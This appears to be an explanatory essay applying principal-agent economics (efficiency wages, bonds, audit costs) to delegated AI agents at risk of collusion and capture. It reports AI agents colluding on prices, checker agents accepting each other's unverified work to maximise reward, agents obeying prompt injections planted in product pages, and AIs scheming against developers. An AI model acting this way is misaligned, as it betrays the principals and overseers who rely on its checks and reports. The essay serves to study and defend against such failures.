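# Keeping Delegated AI Agents Loyal: Supervision, Pay and Contracts Against Collusion and Capture

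## How a delegated AI agent can come to serve someone else

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) with software that lets it work in a loop, planning a step, carrying it out with its tools and looking at the result before planning the next. People and firms use such agents to act on their behalf, and more and more of that work involves other parties, such as a shop, a supplier or another firm's agent. The person or firm the agent works for is called the principal, and the agent is the delegate. Economists studied arrangements like this long before AI agents existed, mostly between employers and workers. They call the main difficulty the principal-agent problem, which is that the delegate acts out of the principal's sight and may have different interests.

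Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, list several products of this kind already on the market, including Google's "Ask for Me", which phones small businesses to ask about prices, and Pine AI (Li's employer), which disputes bills and cancellations with companies. These agents deal with a counterparty, a party whose interests differ from the principal's. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a user's behalf, names three things the user hands over: authority to bind them, private information and a stake in the outcome. American agency law requires anyone in that position to act loyally, stay within their authority, keep confidences, and deal candidly and diligently. Negotiating agents are usually scored on how often they reach a deal and how good the deal is, so an agent could score well while breaching all of these duties.

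The chain of delegation is often longer, because an agent can pass part of its task to a subagent and so become a principal itself. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) asked marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups what they were running in mid-2026. Coding tools started worker agents to handle subtasks in parallel. Elsewhere, few firms deliberately connected their agents, and when one agent handed over to another, it usually passed on the whole context, so there was little chance of anything getting lost. The long chains that worry theorists are therefore common in software but still uncommon in most other businesses.

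### Why the principal sees so little

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, trace the principal's ignorance to three features of LLM agents. Each agent works from a limited span of text, its context window, so others can't see what a subagent has read unless it passes the text on. The agent's policy, the rule that turns what it has read into what it does, is encoded in a vast number of numerical parameters, and a principal who could inspect them all would still struggle to predict what the agent will do. And the principal usually sees only an explanation that the agent produces after answering, which may not match the reasoning the model generated to reach the answer.

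Rauba and colleagues think it is impractical for the principal to keep all the logs and read them. If a human reads them, checking a task can take longer than doing it, and then there is no point in delegating. If a supervising AI reads them, the combined logs of many subagents overflow its context window, and models tend to lose details in long texts. The limit on AI readers looks less permanent, because a supervisor could read the logs in batches. But using subagents would then save little, since the supervisor would have to read everything they read.

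Hidden information causes two problems. Adverse selection arises before delegation, when the principal cannot tell what sort of agent it is taking on, just as a buyer cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one. Moral hazard arises after delegation, when the principal cannot see what the agent does, so the agent can depart from the principal's interest. Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine that yields a find worth either $2,000 or $500. Hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three, but the employer cannot see whether the miner works hard. On a fixed wage the miner slacks, and the employer can expect $1,000. With a $100 bonus paid only for the larger find, the miner works hard, and the employer can expect about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

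The bonus works because the employer can infer something about the effort from the find. When results reveal little about conduct, the principal has to watch the delegate or ask it for a bond, which is a deposit it forfeits if misconduct is proved. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which applies the same theory to AI, repeats the standard caveat that monitoring and bonding reduce the loss from delegation but do not eliminate it.

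Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, whereas a designer can in principle give an AI agent goals that leave it no reason to shirk, so nobody needs to monitor its effort. They also explain that this is hard to do because a designer's reward, like a contract, cannot cover every case in advance, so the designer can't be sure what the agent is optimising. Even an agent that never shirks can cause other problems, such as overpaying.

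### A purchase, a supplier and a checker

A firm that needs equipment might have its main agent delegate the buying to a purchasing subagent, which collects quotes, negotiates and places the order. A supplier would gain if the subagent accepted an inflated price. A checking agent reviews the purchase before the firm pays, but the firm itself sees only an invoice and a note that the purchase passed review. If the price is high, the firm can't tell from the invoice whether the market moved, the subagent negotiated badly, or an agent was serving the supplier.

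Suppose the supplier offers the subagent something for accepting the price. That is a side deal, an agreement hidden from the principal in which a delegate gives a favour in return for money, help, information or another favour. Two quantities count against taking the side payment, B. One is the detection probability, p, the chance that someone finds a given act of misconduct and traces it to the subagent. The other is the pay above its next best option that the subagent would lose along with its post, which economists call a rent. For a human buyer, the rent is roughly the salary minus what the next job would pay. For a piece of software, it is much less clear what would count as rent (a budget, future tasks, continued running?), and a good part of the disagreement over AI agents is about whether they have any to lose.

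Collusion covers side deals and any other coordination between a delegate and another party that benefits them, or breaks the principal's rules, at the principal's expense. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, define it in a way that an auditor can measure: a group of two or more agents colludes if its choices leave the system's intended objective at least a set amount below what normal working would have achieved. An auditor can apply this test without establishing intent, which *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns may be impossible with an AI system. Used alone, the test would also count an honest mistake by two agents as collusion, so Nakamura and colleagues examine the agents' messages to each other as well as their actions.

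Capture is a lasting state in which a delegate or supervisor serves a party other than its principal, whether or not they have made a deal. For example, a purchasing subagent that keeps buying from the same overpriced supplier month after month is captured even if the supplier never paid it, whereas one that takes a single bribe has colluded.

### Four routes, not all of which need a motive

The purchasing subagent might come to serve the supplier in at least four ways, only some of which require the agent to want something. Here, an agent "wants" something if its behaviour shifts towards whatever brings it more of some reward, whether or not it has feelings. The distinction matters in practice because pay and penalties can only influence an agent that wants something in this sense.

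The classic case is a deal with the counterparty, in which the supplier pays B and the subagent accepts the price. This works only if the agent wants something the supplier can offer. *Agentic Copyright* describes a February 2026 Andon Labs report in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 competed with other agents in a simulated business. The model proposed common price levels to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Customers stood to lose from that arrangement, not the model's own principal, so it is evidence that agents will make deals nobody asked for, but not yet that they will betray the party they work for.

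An agent and its checker can become lenient with each other without any outsider's involvement. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, builds on an experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents repeatedly review each other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept the other's work only after seeing its complete log, but the log is always too long to send through the message channel. The agents score points for verdicts that turn out right, and accepting usually earns points. In 94% of runs across ten models, both agents at some point accepted work without the complete log. Some pairs openly agreed to do this, and in others one agent privately relaxed the rule. In a similar test in *PROVE* (2026), one agent resolved to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine, prioritizing reward maximization".

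The 94% is not an estimate of how often checkers become lenient in general, because the only way to obey the rule was to reject everything. It is more telling that Cahyono's pairs still accepted each other's unverified work in 56% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model, after being told that the reward had ended. A reward seems necessary to start this kind of leniency but not to keep it going.

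A vendor or sponsor can steer an agent without offering it a deal, even if the agent has no wants of its own. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) sent shopping agents into nine simulated marketplaces with requests that one product satisfied best. In neutral shops, the agents bought that product 78.6% of the time. The figure fell to 17.3% when the shops kept the same products and prices but used familiar commercial devices such as sponsored slots, scarcity notices and costs that appear late. In one variation, the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the move, they bought it in 48 of 60.

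The other party to a deal can do the same thing in conversation. Li and Shi give the example of an agent selling a used car for an owner who wants at least $12,000 and doesn't want the buyer to know it. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent tells him. The buyer then says he has other cars to see, and the agent accepts $11,500. Li and Shi attribute such failures to training that rewards deferring to whoever is speaking, which becomes a problem when the speaker is the other party. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a subtler form of steering, in which a platform asks the user only about features on which its favoured product excels. Although the recommending agent follows the answers faithfully, it may pick a product that the user would have ranked lower if asked about every feature.

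Some findings suggest that agents can resist commercial influence. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that shopping agents mark down items labelled "Sponsored", although they favour items endorsed by the platform. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user instruction of thirty tokens, or about two dozen words, stopped sponsored recommendations from swaying any of the twelve models tested. This is encouraging where the bias is in how an assistant words its advice, but it is less clear that such an instruction helps when the platform decides what the agent sees. In the largest shop tested by Li, Epperson and colleagues, which had over 2,000 products, the strongest set-up fell from making the best purchase in 90% of runs to making it in none, and all of those failed runs stopped on page 1 of 88.

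The remaining route is recruitment by an outsider with no part in the transaction. In the best-known form, prompt injection, the outsider plants instructions in text the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. A fraudster might hide a line in a product page that redirects the order to his own shop. The agent complies because it mistakes whose instructions count, not in return for anything. An outsider could also offer the agent an inducement, which would be a bribe like the supplier's.

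Bribery requires the agent to have a motive. A motive also helps leniency between agents to start, but steering and planted instructions work without one. Doubling the purchasing subagent's rent would therefore have done nothing to counter the sponsored slot.

### Four views on prevention

Proposals for keeping delegates loyal fall into four groups, which a principal can combine:

- Pay the delegate more than it could get elsewhere, so that it has a post worth keeping. Economists' efficiency-wage models work out how much more.
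- Supervise closely, with logs, checks and audits that push up p.
- Write contracts under which no side deal leaves its parties better off than honest conduct, an idea from economic models of supervisors who collude with the people they supervise.
- Build loyalty into the agent or the task, so that an offer has no pull or no opening. *Loyal Agents* (2026) is an attempt at training agents to do this; one of its simpler baselines is a prompt that has the agent ask itself which information from others may be biased and what it should keep private.

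They disagree on three points. The first is whether pay or auditing changes conduct in practice. High pay deters a delegate only if it might lose that pay, so a well-paid subagent that is never caught keeps both the pay and the bribe. Auditing achieves little against a delegate with nothing to lose. In theory, then, each depends on the other, but most of the evidence on which one changes conduct in practice comes from human officials.

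It is also unclear whether AI agents respond to stakes at all. Reid and colleagues say that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents, whose identities are transient. But *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models' behaviour changed with the contract and with what others could observe. Both could be right, since a model that plays a game about contracts much as textbook theory predicts may still not respond to the threat of replacement when it does real work.

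The last dispute is about using one AI agent to check another. Organisations have long separated duties so that nobody can both start and approve an important transaction, and Reid and colleagues recommend doing the same with AI. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may be better than people at monitoring other AI agents, which act at speeds and in ways that people can't follow. They add that this gap could also let agents cheat without any human detecting it. But the checking agent is a delegate too, open to the same bribes, habits, sales tactics and planted instructions as the agent it checks. If both run on the same model, they may also share flaws, so a misleading product page that fools the buying agent may well fool the checking agent.

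## The case for paying agents more than they could get elsewhere

An employer can make bribes unattractive by making the job worth keeping. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied this idea to people who enforce the law, such as police officers and auditors. A big advantage is that the employer doesn't need to foresee who will offer a bribe or what they will want for it. If the purchasing subagent has a lot to lose, it has the same reason to refuse a bribe from the supplier as from a fraudster, even if nobody thought to forbid that kind of offer.

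Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets the model out in a few lines. An agent earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. Someone offers it a bribe, B. If it accepts, then with probability p the employer finds out, and the agent loses both the post and the bribe and falls back on v. Otherwise it ends up with w + B. An honest agent simply gets w, so honesty pays if

w ≥ pv + (1 − p)(w + B),

which rearranges to

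w − v ≥ B(1 − p)/p.

The left-hand side is the agent's rent. To deter a bribe of 100, the rent has to be at least 100 if the employer catches half of all bribes, 900 if it catches one in ten, and 9,900 if it catches one in a hundred. Pay is therefore a fairly cheap deterrent when detection is likely, but it becomes very expensive as the chance of detection falls.

These figures assume that the employer can confiscate the bribe. If the agent keeps it after dismissal, the required rent rises to B/p, or 1,000 at p = 0.1. That formula may be better for an AI agent bribed with information or a returned favour, which is hard to confiscate.

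A fine of 900 would deter the agent as well as a rent of 900 and save the employer the rent, but most employees couldn't pay a large enough fine. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, which treats theft by staff as a form of shirking, notes that some principal-agent models recommend extreme punishments because harsh penalties allow an employer to check very rarely. Governments can't impose such punishments because law and ordinary fairness require punishments to fit the crime. A rent avoids this problem by giving the agent something to lose, which the employer can then threaten to take away.

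The probability of detection, p, may also depend on how many other officials are honest. In an example from Olken, p equals the share who are honest, perhaps because they report corrupt colleagues. With a bribe of 100 and a rent of 100, an official stays honest if fewer than half of the others are corrupt and takes bribes if more than half are. A temporary pay rise or crackdown could then have a permanent effect by moving the office from mostly corrupt to mostly honest. Copies of one AI model tend to behave alike, so if they report on each other, the whole group could easily be honest or corrupt together.

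### Getting the premium back

Rents are expensive, but Becker and Stigler suggested that the employer could recover them by selling the job. In the example with p = 0.1, the employer charges 900 for the post and then pays 900 above the market wage. The agent earns only the market wage overall, but once it has paid the fee it has 900 to lose. The fee works as a bond, except that the agent gets it back through its wages.

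As Olken points out, the employer could in theory audit less and less, raise the fee to match, and deter corruption at almost no cost. In practice, a high fee gives the employer a reason to dismiss people who have done nothing wrong, keep their fees and sell the posts again. So the employer still has to do some real auditing, and how much to spend on it is a separate calculation.

In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) make the same objection to bonds in general. Outsiders usually can't observe whether a worker shirked, so they can't tell whether the employer fired the worker for shirking or to keep the bond. Workers may also lack the money, especially when shirking is unlikely to be detected and the bond therefore has to be large. Borrowing it doesn't help much, because a worker who can go bankrupt has little more to fear from default than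 from dismissal.

Deferred pay has the same weakness. A firm that underpays now and promises more later is in effect holding a bond, and it gains by firing people just before the higher pay begins. Concern for its reputation restrains it somewhat, but job applicants often can't tell which past dismissals were justified. Akerlof and Katz found that, in several simplified cases with no upfront bond, paying a premium costs the firm less than relying on deferred pay and tolerating shirking early in the contract.

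A subagent has no savings with which to buy its job. Its vendor could put up the money as a bond, but then the vendor bears the risk of losing it, and the bond deters the subagent only if the vendor can control the subagent. Having AI agents post their own deposits raises problems of contract design.

### Pay over a longer stay

The sum above covers a single temptation. A delegate that keeps its post for months may meet many, and it will weigh them against everything it expects to earn from staying. Shapiro and Stiglitz worked out the wage needed in that setting, although their worker is tempted to slack, not to take bribes. Their model uses these quantities:

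- w is the wage per period, and e is what the effort of working costs the worker.
- r is the rate at which the worker discounts the future.
- b is the rate at which jobs end for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as relocation.
- q is the rate at which the firm catches a worker who shirks. The firm then fires that worker.
- Vu is the value of being unemployed, counting everything the worker can expect from then on, including later jobs.

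Let VN be the value of having the job and working, and VS the value of having it and shirking. Then

rVN = w − e + b(Vu − VN)

rVS = w + (b + q)(Vu − VS).

Both equations treat the job like an investment. The return on holding it equals what it yields now plus the expected gain or loss from a change of state, which here is the loss of the job. A shirker saves e but loses the job at the rate b + q, whereas a worker who makes the effort loses it only at the rate b. Working is the better choice when VN is at least as large as VS, and solving for the wage gives the no-shirking condition:

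w ≥ rVu + (r + b + q)e/q.

The first term, rVu, is what the worker could expect per period without this job. The second covers the effort, e, plus a premium of e(r + b)/q that keeps the worker from shirking.

Shapiro and Stiglitz did not apply the condition to bribes, but the change is small. Suppose that honesty takes no effort and that a corrupt delegate receives B in every period until the principal catches it. The honest delegate's equation loses its e, and the corrupt delegate's gains a B. Solving as before gives

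w − rVu ≥ B(r + b)/q.

The table shows this calculation for a bribe of 100 per period, with r = 0.01 and q = 0.1. The figures are illustrative, calculated from the adapted condition rather than estimated from data.

| | Long-lived delegate (b = 0.04) | Short-lived delegate (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay if honest | 25 periods | about 1.1 periods |
| Chance of catching a persistent bribe-taker before it leaves anyway | 71% | 10% |
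| Premium needed per period | 50 | 910 |
| Value of the premium over the whole stay | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is the same for both because the rent at stake must be worth B/q, however long the delegate stays. A long-lived delegate can collect it in small instalments, while a short-lived one has to get nearly all of it at once. The principal pays each delegate about 1,000 either way, but gets 25 periods of honest work from the long-lived delegate and only one from the short-lived one.

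### Single-task subagents and redeployed copies

Paying a subagent more than it could get elsewhere does little to keep it loyal if it exists for only one purchase. The subagent will soon be gone whatever it does, so it has very little to lose from being dismissed. The principal may not check the purchase until the subagent has stopped running, when dismissal is no longer possible.

The principal could withhold the premium until after an audit, or tie it to something that outlasts the task, such as the model's share of the firm's future work. Either would effectively lengthen the subagent's stay for the purposes of the formula. But both require the subagent to care about what happens after its run ends, which goes well beyond wanting a higher score on its current task.

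Redeployment can also weaken the threat of dismissal. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that if a fired worker can immediately get a similar job, no wage will stop shirking, because the worker loses nothing by being dismissed. Raising pay everywhere doesn't help, since it makes the next job better too. In their model, higher pay leads firms to hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment deters shirking because a dismissed worker has to wait for another job.

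The size of the effect depends on how long the wait is. Suppose a dismissed delegate finds an equally well-paid post at a rate a. In the bribe version, its pay must then exceed what it gets while idle by B(a + b + r)/q. Using the figures for the long-lived delegate, the gap is 100 if the average wait is twenty periods, 1,050 if it is one period, and 10,050 if it is a tenth of a period. (These too are calculations from the adapted model.)

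Dismissal is a weak threat to a single-task subagent. An operator can shut down a misbehaving subagent and start a fresh copy of the same model within seconds, with no record of what the last one did. If the model cares about copies of it continuing to run, it has lost nothing. If it cares only about its own run, dismissal ends a run that was about to end anyway.

A work history that follows the agent would help deter side deals. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are identical, so being fired carries no stigma, but they accept that in real labour markets stigma might discipline workers even without unemployment. A firm could create a similar stigma by removing a model from all of its work after one proven side deal. If only two or three models can do the job, that penalty may be too heavy for the threat to be believed.

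### When the bribe rises with the pay

So far B has been fixed, but the supplier chooses how much to offer. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, study an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and can take money to underreport it. The regulator can reward the inspector for the fines it collects and penalise both sides when it discovers a bribe. *VI. Incentive Payments for Civil Servants* (2013) explains that, in this model, slightly increasing the inspector's reward or penalty may only lead to a bigger bribe, because the inspector has more to lose and the factory is still willing to pay. Corruption stops only when the increase is large enough that the inspector demands more than the factory will pay.

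In the purchasing example, suppose the inflated price is worth 300 to the supplier and p is 0.1. A subagent with a rent of 900 will take any bribe over 100. If the firm doubles the rent to 1,800, the subagent will want more than 200, which the supplier will still pay. The firm must triple the rent to 2,700 to raise the subagent's price to 300, where the supplier no longer gains from the bribe. The B in the efficiency-wage formula should therefore be the most the counterparty would pay, not the bribe it offers first.

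Penalising the supplier also helps deter the deal. If the supplier expects to pay a fine of 1,000 one time in ten, the deal is worth 100 less to it, and a rent of 1,800 is enough. A firm whose delegates deal with rich counterparties over large sums might gain more from such penalties than from raising pay further.

Mookherjee and Png also find that raising the penalty for corruption can increase pollution. A likely reason is that the prospect of a bribe motivates the inspector to look for pollution. Removing the bribe removes that motive unless the regulator provides another. Mookherjee and Png conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to get an inspector to work and that society should eliminate it. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, note that this conclusion depends on assuming unlimited fines.

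Polinsky and Shavell's model limits the fine to what the offender owns, which is $10,000 in their example. An officer with most of the bargaining power settles for a bribe of $7,000. The officer can also extort money from innocent people by threatening to frame them. Both practices weaken deterrence, because bribery lets offenders pay less than the fine and extortion makes innocent people pay too. Without corruption, the threat of a fine would deter anyone who stood to gain less than $1,100 from the offence. With corruption, it deters only those who stand to gain less than $539.

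The state could pay the officer a reward for each offence reported. An officer who takes a bribe gives up the reward, so if the reward were as large as the fine, no bribe would satisfy both the officer and the offender. But such a reward would also make it more profitable to frame innocent people and let officers demand more money for leaving them alone. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best reward might be quite low or quite high, depending on which problem is worse.

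A firm that wanted to pay its checking agent would face the same choice. If the checker earns something for every purchase it rejects, the supplier will struggle to outbid the firm, but the checker will gain from rejecting good purchases. A rent attached to the post avoids this because the checker keeps it whichever verdict it gives, but the rent also gives the checker no particular reason to check carefully. Becker and Stigler went further towards paying by results and proposed handing law enforcement over to private parties. Landes and Posner examine that proposal in *The Private Enforcement of Law*.

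### When honesty costs more than it saves

A principal might do better to accept some bribery than to pay for honesty. In *Taxes and Bribery*, Besley and McLaren (1993) compare three wages that a government could offer its tax inspectors. The reservation wage matches what they could earn elsewhere and attracts both honest and dishonest people. The efficiency wage is high enough to deter bribery. The third, which they call a capitulation wage, is below what inspectors could earn elsewhere, so only people who expect to take bribes apply. Besley and McLaren judge each wage by the tax it brings in after administrative costs, and any of the three can bring in the most.

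A government may knowingly hire only dishonest officials because they accept low wages. Wadho (2012), in *Steal If You Need. Capitulation Wages with Endogenous Monitoring*, quotes a Pakistani tax inspector whose employer expected him to cover about 6,000 rupees a month in petrol, paper, photocopying and postage for official work. The inspector asked, "Am I mad to pay it from my pocket?"

Wadho extends the model by letting the government choose how closely to audit, and finds that capitulation is the best policy where auditing is costly. He also disputes Besley and McLaren's result that the efficiency wage does best when dishonesty is common. In his model, an inspector can take a bribe only from a taxpayer who is also willing to cheat, so more dishonesty means more such meetings and a larger expected income from bribes. The wage needed to keep inspectors honest is therefore highest where dishonesty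 is most common.

A firm can do a rough version of this calculation for its purchasing subagents. Suppose that a corrupt purchase costs the firm 300, that the supplier will pay up to 100 for one, and that every subagent would accept a bribe if it gained by doing so. The rent is worth paying only if it is below 300, which requires p to be above 0.25. If only half of the subagents are corruptible and the firm can't tell which, it has to pay the rent to all of them to avoid an average loss of 150, and p must be above 0.4. At p = 0.1, the firm would spend 900 to avoid a loss of at most 300.

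Low pay drives honest people out of the tax office, but an AI agent doesn't choose its employer and won't leave for a better offer. A firm that pays its agents nothing therefore doesn't end up keeping mainly the dishonest ones. This makes paying nothing more reasonable for AI agents than for tax inspectors, provided the agents were honest to begin with.

### What an AI could be paid in

There are at least four candidates for an AI agent's pay, which fit the models to very different degrees.

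Training reward is the most familiar. In reinforcement learning, the trainer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts its parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The Becker-Stigler calculation also applies here: if taking a bribe brings a higher average score than refusing it, training will tend to produce a model that takes bribes. But a trainer doesn't need to pay a rent, because it can impose the enormous penalties that employers can't, such as deducting 900 points for each bribe it catches. Scoring normally stops when the model is deployed, however, and training reward then no longer works as pay and affects the model only through the habits it formed in training.

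For an AI agent, continued deployment is the closest thing to keeping a job. It could count as a rent for a model whose aims reach beyond its current task, since the model can pursue them only while someone runs it. A model without such aims would lose nothing by being replaced. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models respond to the threat of replacement.

A compute budget is easier to adjust. The principal could give a subagent with a clean record more processing time, more tool calls or the right to start subagents of its own, and withdraw them after misconduct. These resources are useful for almost any goal, and the principal can measure them. But the subagent also needs its budget to do the task, so withdrawing it hurts the principal as well. Setting the budget too low could backfire, as it did with the Pakistani inspector's expenses, if the subagent can finish its work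 only by accepting help from the other side.

The remaining candidate is a reward promised for later, such as resources for the AI to use as it likes after its work is over. In principle this suits short-lived agents, since the reward doesn't depend on how long they run. But the AI has to believe the promise, and the reward has to be conditional on good conduct. If the developer offered the same benefits to agents dismissed for taking bribes, that would raise Vu and make dismissal less of a threat, as unemployment benefit does in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model.

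### Offers to AIs that are already disloyal

The most developed proposals for paying AIs concern a more alarming agent than a purchasing assistant. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) discusses deals with AIs whose aims conflict with their developers' and which conspire against them. Its example is an AI company in March 2028 that has automated software engineering and whose safety team has no idea whether its newest model is scheming. The company might pay such a model to admit its real aims and cooperate.

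The argument depends on what the AI could get without a deal. Shlegeris writes in a summary of *Making deals with early schemers* that an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse any such deal, but an earlier and weaker one may not have other good options. In the terms of the wage models, its Vu is low, so a modest offer could be enough. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* adds that some AIs may have limited wants, so a small share of the far future's resources would satisfy them. Such an AI could value a safe, modest payment more than a small chance of getting everything.

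This is closer to a reward for confession than to an efficiency wage, and it has the same problem that Polinsky and Shavell found with rewards. If a developer pays AIs to say they are disloyal, loyal ones may say it too. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for the admission and more for convincing evidence that it is true, and treating the AI's decision to accept or refuse as evidence about whether it was scheming.

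The AI may doubt the offer because it cannot sue a developer that breaks its word, and the developer controls much of what it sees. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) addresses this problem. One idea in the wider discussion is to have an independent foundation, staffed by people who care about its mission, hold the payment. The AI would then have to trust the foundation more than the company. Another idea is that promises are easier to believe when an AI works on the open internet, because faking the whole world around it would be much harder for a developer than faking a single email.

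The two ideas answer Shapiro and Stiglitz's objection to bonds, because both make it harder for the party that owes the money to cheat, but they don't give a firm a practical way to pay its purchasing subagent. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that a small group of developers, researchers or funders could start and, for simplicity, considers deals that need not be repeated with the same AI. An efficiency wage requires repeated payments, because the agent has to fear losing the next one.

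### Whether competition would remove the rent

In the models above, the principal pays a rent on purpose. In 2020 the researchers Carlier and Davidson began an exchange about rents that AI agents might obtain whether or not anyone intended it. The economist Robin Hanson had questioned AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's account of AI risk, in which AI systems gradually gain influence at humanity's expense. Hanson read it as an ordinary agency problem with extraordinarily large rents, and thought that people who expected such an outcome should explain why AI would be so unlike the cases economists had already studied.

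When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano, he did not think his account required unusual rents. Ordinary rents would be enough if AI systems saved them and eventually had more influence than people. Economic models could help estimate the size of the rents, but not what the AIs would do with them. Carlier and Davidson also warned against relying on existing models, because their results change a lot with their assumptions. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

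If Christiano is right, the wage models leave out a cost of paying for loyalty. A rent that keeps each agent honest would, across millions of agents, transfer a great deal of wealth or computing power to AI systems. This matters little for an agent switched off after each task, since it can't save anything, but a rent also has the least influence on such an agent.

Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that the rents would exist. He argued that if many agents can do the job, they should undercut one another until they earn no more than their next best option would pay. Carlier and Davidson had themselves pointed out that AI agents are easy to copy, which would make competition fiercer than it is among people. They withdrew their claim that agents would inevitably earn rents, saying instead that agents could earn them and that only near-perfect competition would remove them completely. Dai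 still wanted to see a model in which poor monitoring, rather than a shortage of competitors, creates the rents.

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, competition doesn't push the wage down. Unemployed workers would take a job for less than the going wage, but firms turn them down because they would shirk at the lower wage and can't credibly promise otherwise. Dai's objection applies again if workers can post bonds, because they can then compete by offering to pay for the job, as Becker and Stigler proposed, and the fee absorbs the rent. A subagent with no assets can't pay such a fee, so it could keep its rent however many copies compete with it, as long as the principal believes that a copy working for nothing would take the supplier's bribe.

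## The case for close supervision and audits

Rents are expensive mainly because principals catch so few bribes. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the rent needed to deter a bribe of 100 from 900 to 100, so a firm that could raise p that much for less than 800 per purchase would save money. People who favour supervision think the principal should spend on detection first and use pay only to counter the temptation that remains.

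### Rare checks and heavy penalties

In theory, the cheapest way to supervise is to check rarely and punish heavily. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, separated how much a government spends on police and courts, which helps determine an offender's chance of being caught and convicted, from how severely it punishes those it convicts. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that the aim is to minimise the total loss from crime and from fighting it, not to eliminate crime. A fine of 1,000 with an even chance of conviction costs an offender 500 on average, as does a fine of 50,000 with a one-in-a-hundred chance. Convicting half of all offenders takes a lot of police, whereas a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. The government can therefore cut the police budget, raise the fine and keep the average punishment the same.

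There is a limit to this if offenders enjoy a gamble, because a likelier conviction then deters them more than a harsher sentence does. For a delegate, though, the bigger obstacle is limited liability. Let L be the most that the principal can take from a delegate it catches, counting fines, any bond and the rent. A bribe of B stops being worthwhile when pL is at least (1 − p)B, which means that

p ≥ B/(B + L).

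To deter a bribe of 100, the firm must catch one bribe in a hundred if L is 9,900, half if L is 100, 80% if L is 25, and all of them if L is zero. A subagent with no assets and no interest in keeping its post has an L of zero, so the firm can't use Becker's cheap combination of rare detection and heavy penalties on it.

A large penalty may still deter the supplier, which has assets and can sign a contract with a penalty clause. A one-in-ten chance of paying 3,000 would cancel the supplier's gain of 300 from the inflated price and leave it nothing to offer the subagent.

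### How much checking to buy

If the subagent does value its post, the firm can raise L by paying a rent, and then it has to split its money between rent and checking. Suppose that checking costs 400p per purchase, so that 40 buys a one-in-ten chance of catching a bribe and 400 buys certainty. Deterring a bribe of 100 then costs

100(1 − p)/p + 400p.

At p = 0.25, the firm pays a rent of 300 and spends 100 on checking, for a total of 400. At p = 0.8, the rent falls to 25 but checking costs 320, for a total of 345. The total is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 300. The slope of the total cost, −100/p² + 400, is zero there, so a little more checking costs as much as it saves in rent.

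If certainty costs c instead of 400, the best p is √(B/c), or 1 if c is at most B. The table shows how the best p changes with c for a bribe of 100.

| Cost of certain detection (c) | Best p | Rent | Spending on checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 225 | 0.67 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

As checking gets cheaper, the firm checks more but spends less on it overall. Once checking everything costs no more than the bribe, the firm should do so and pay no rent.

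Deterrence must also be worth its cost to the firm. With a loss of 300 per corrupt purchase, deterrence breaks even at c = 400 if every subagent is corruptible, and at about c = 156 if only half are.

The weakest assumption here is that each extra point of detection costs the same. The last few bribes are probably the best hidden, so raising detection from 90% to 95% is likely to cost far more than raising it from 10% to 15%. If costs rise this way, the firm would usually stop short of certain detection and keep paying some rent.

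### Which signals are worth collecting

Checks can also lead the firm to dismiss an honest subagent by mistake. If this happens with probability e, the required rent rises to B(1 − p)/(p − e), because honesty no longer guarantees the post. With p = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the required rent is 125 instead of 100. If checks lead the firm to dismiss honest and bribed subagents equally often, no rent can deter bribery.

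So it matters what the firm looks at as well as how often. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) shows which information belongs in a contract. If the principal already sees an outcome x, such as the price paid, using another signal y improves the contract only if y carries information about the delegate's action that x doesn't. In statistical terms, y is useless when x is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the principal knows x, the chance of seeing any particular y is the same whatever the delegate did.

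A signal can help a firm judge a delegate even if it measures something the delegate has no influence over. Suppose that one subagent in ten takes bribes, that a bribed one always pays 300 too much, and that an honest one pays that much extra in 20% of purchases, mostly because the market has risen. When the firm sees the high price, the chance of a bribe is 36%. Suppose it then checks a market index and finds that prices are flat, and that in a flat market honest subagents overpay this much only 2% of the time. The chance of a bribe is now 85%, because the index has ruled out a market rise as the explanation.

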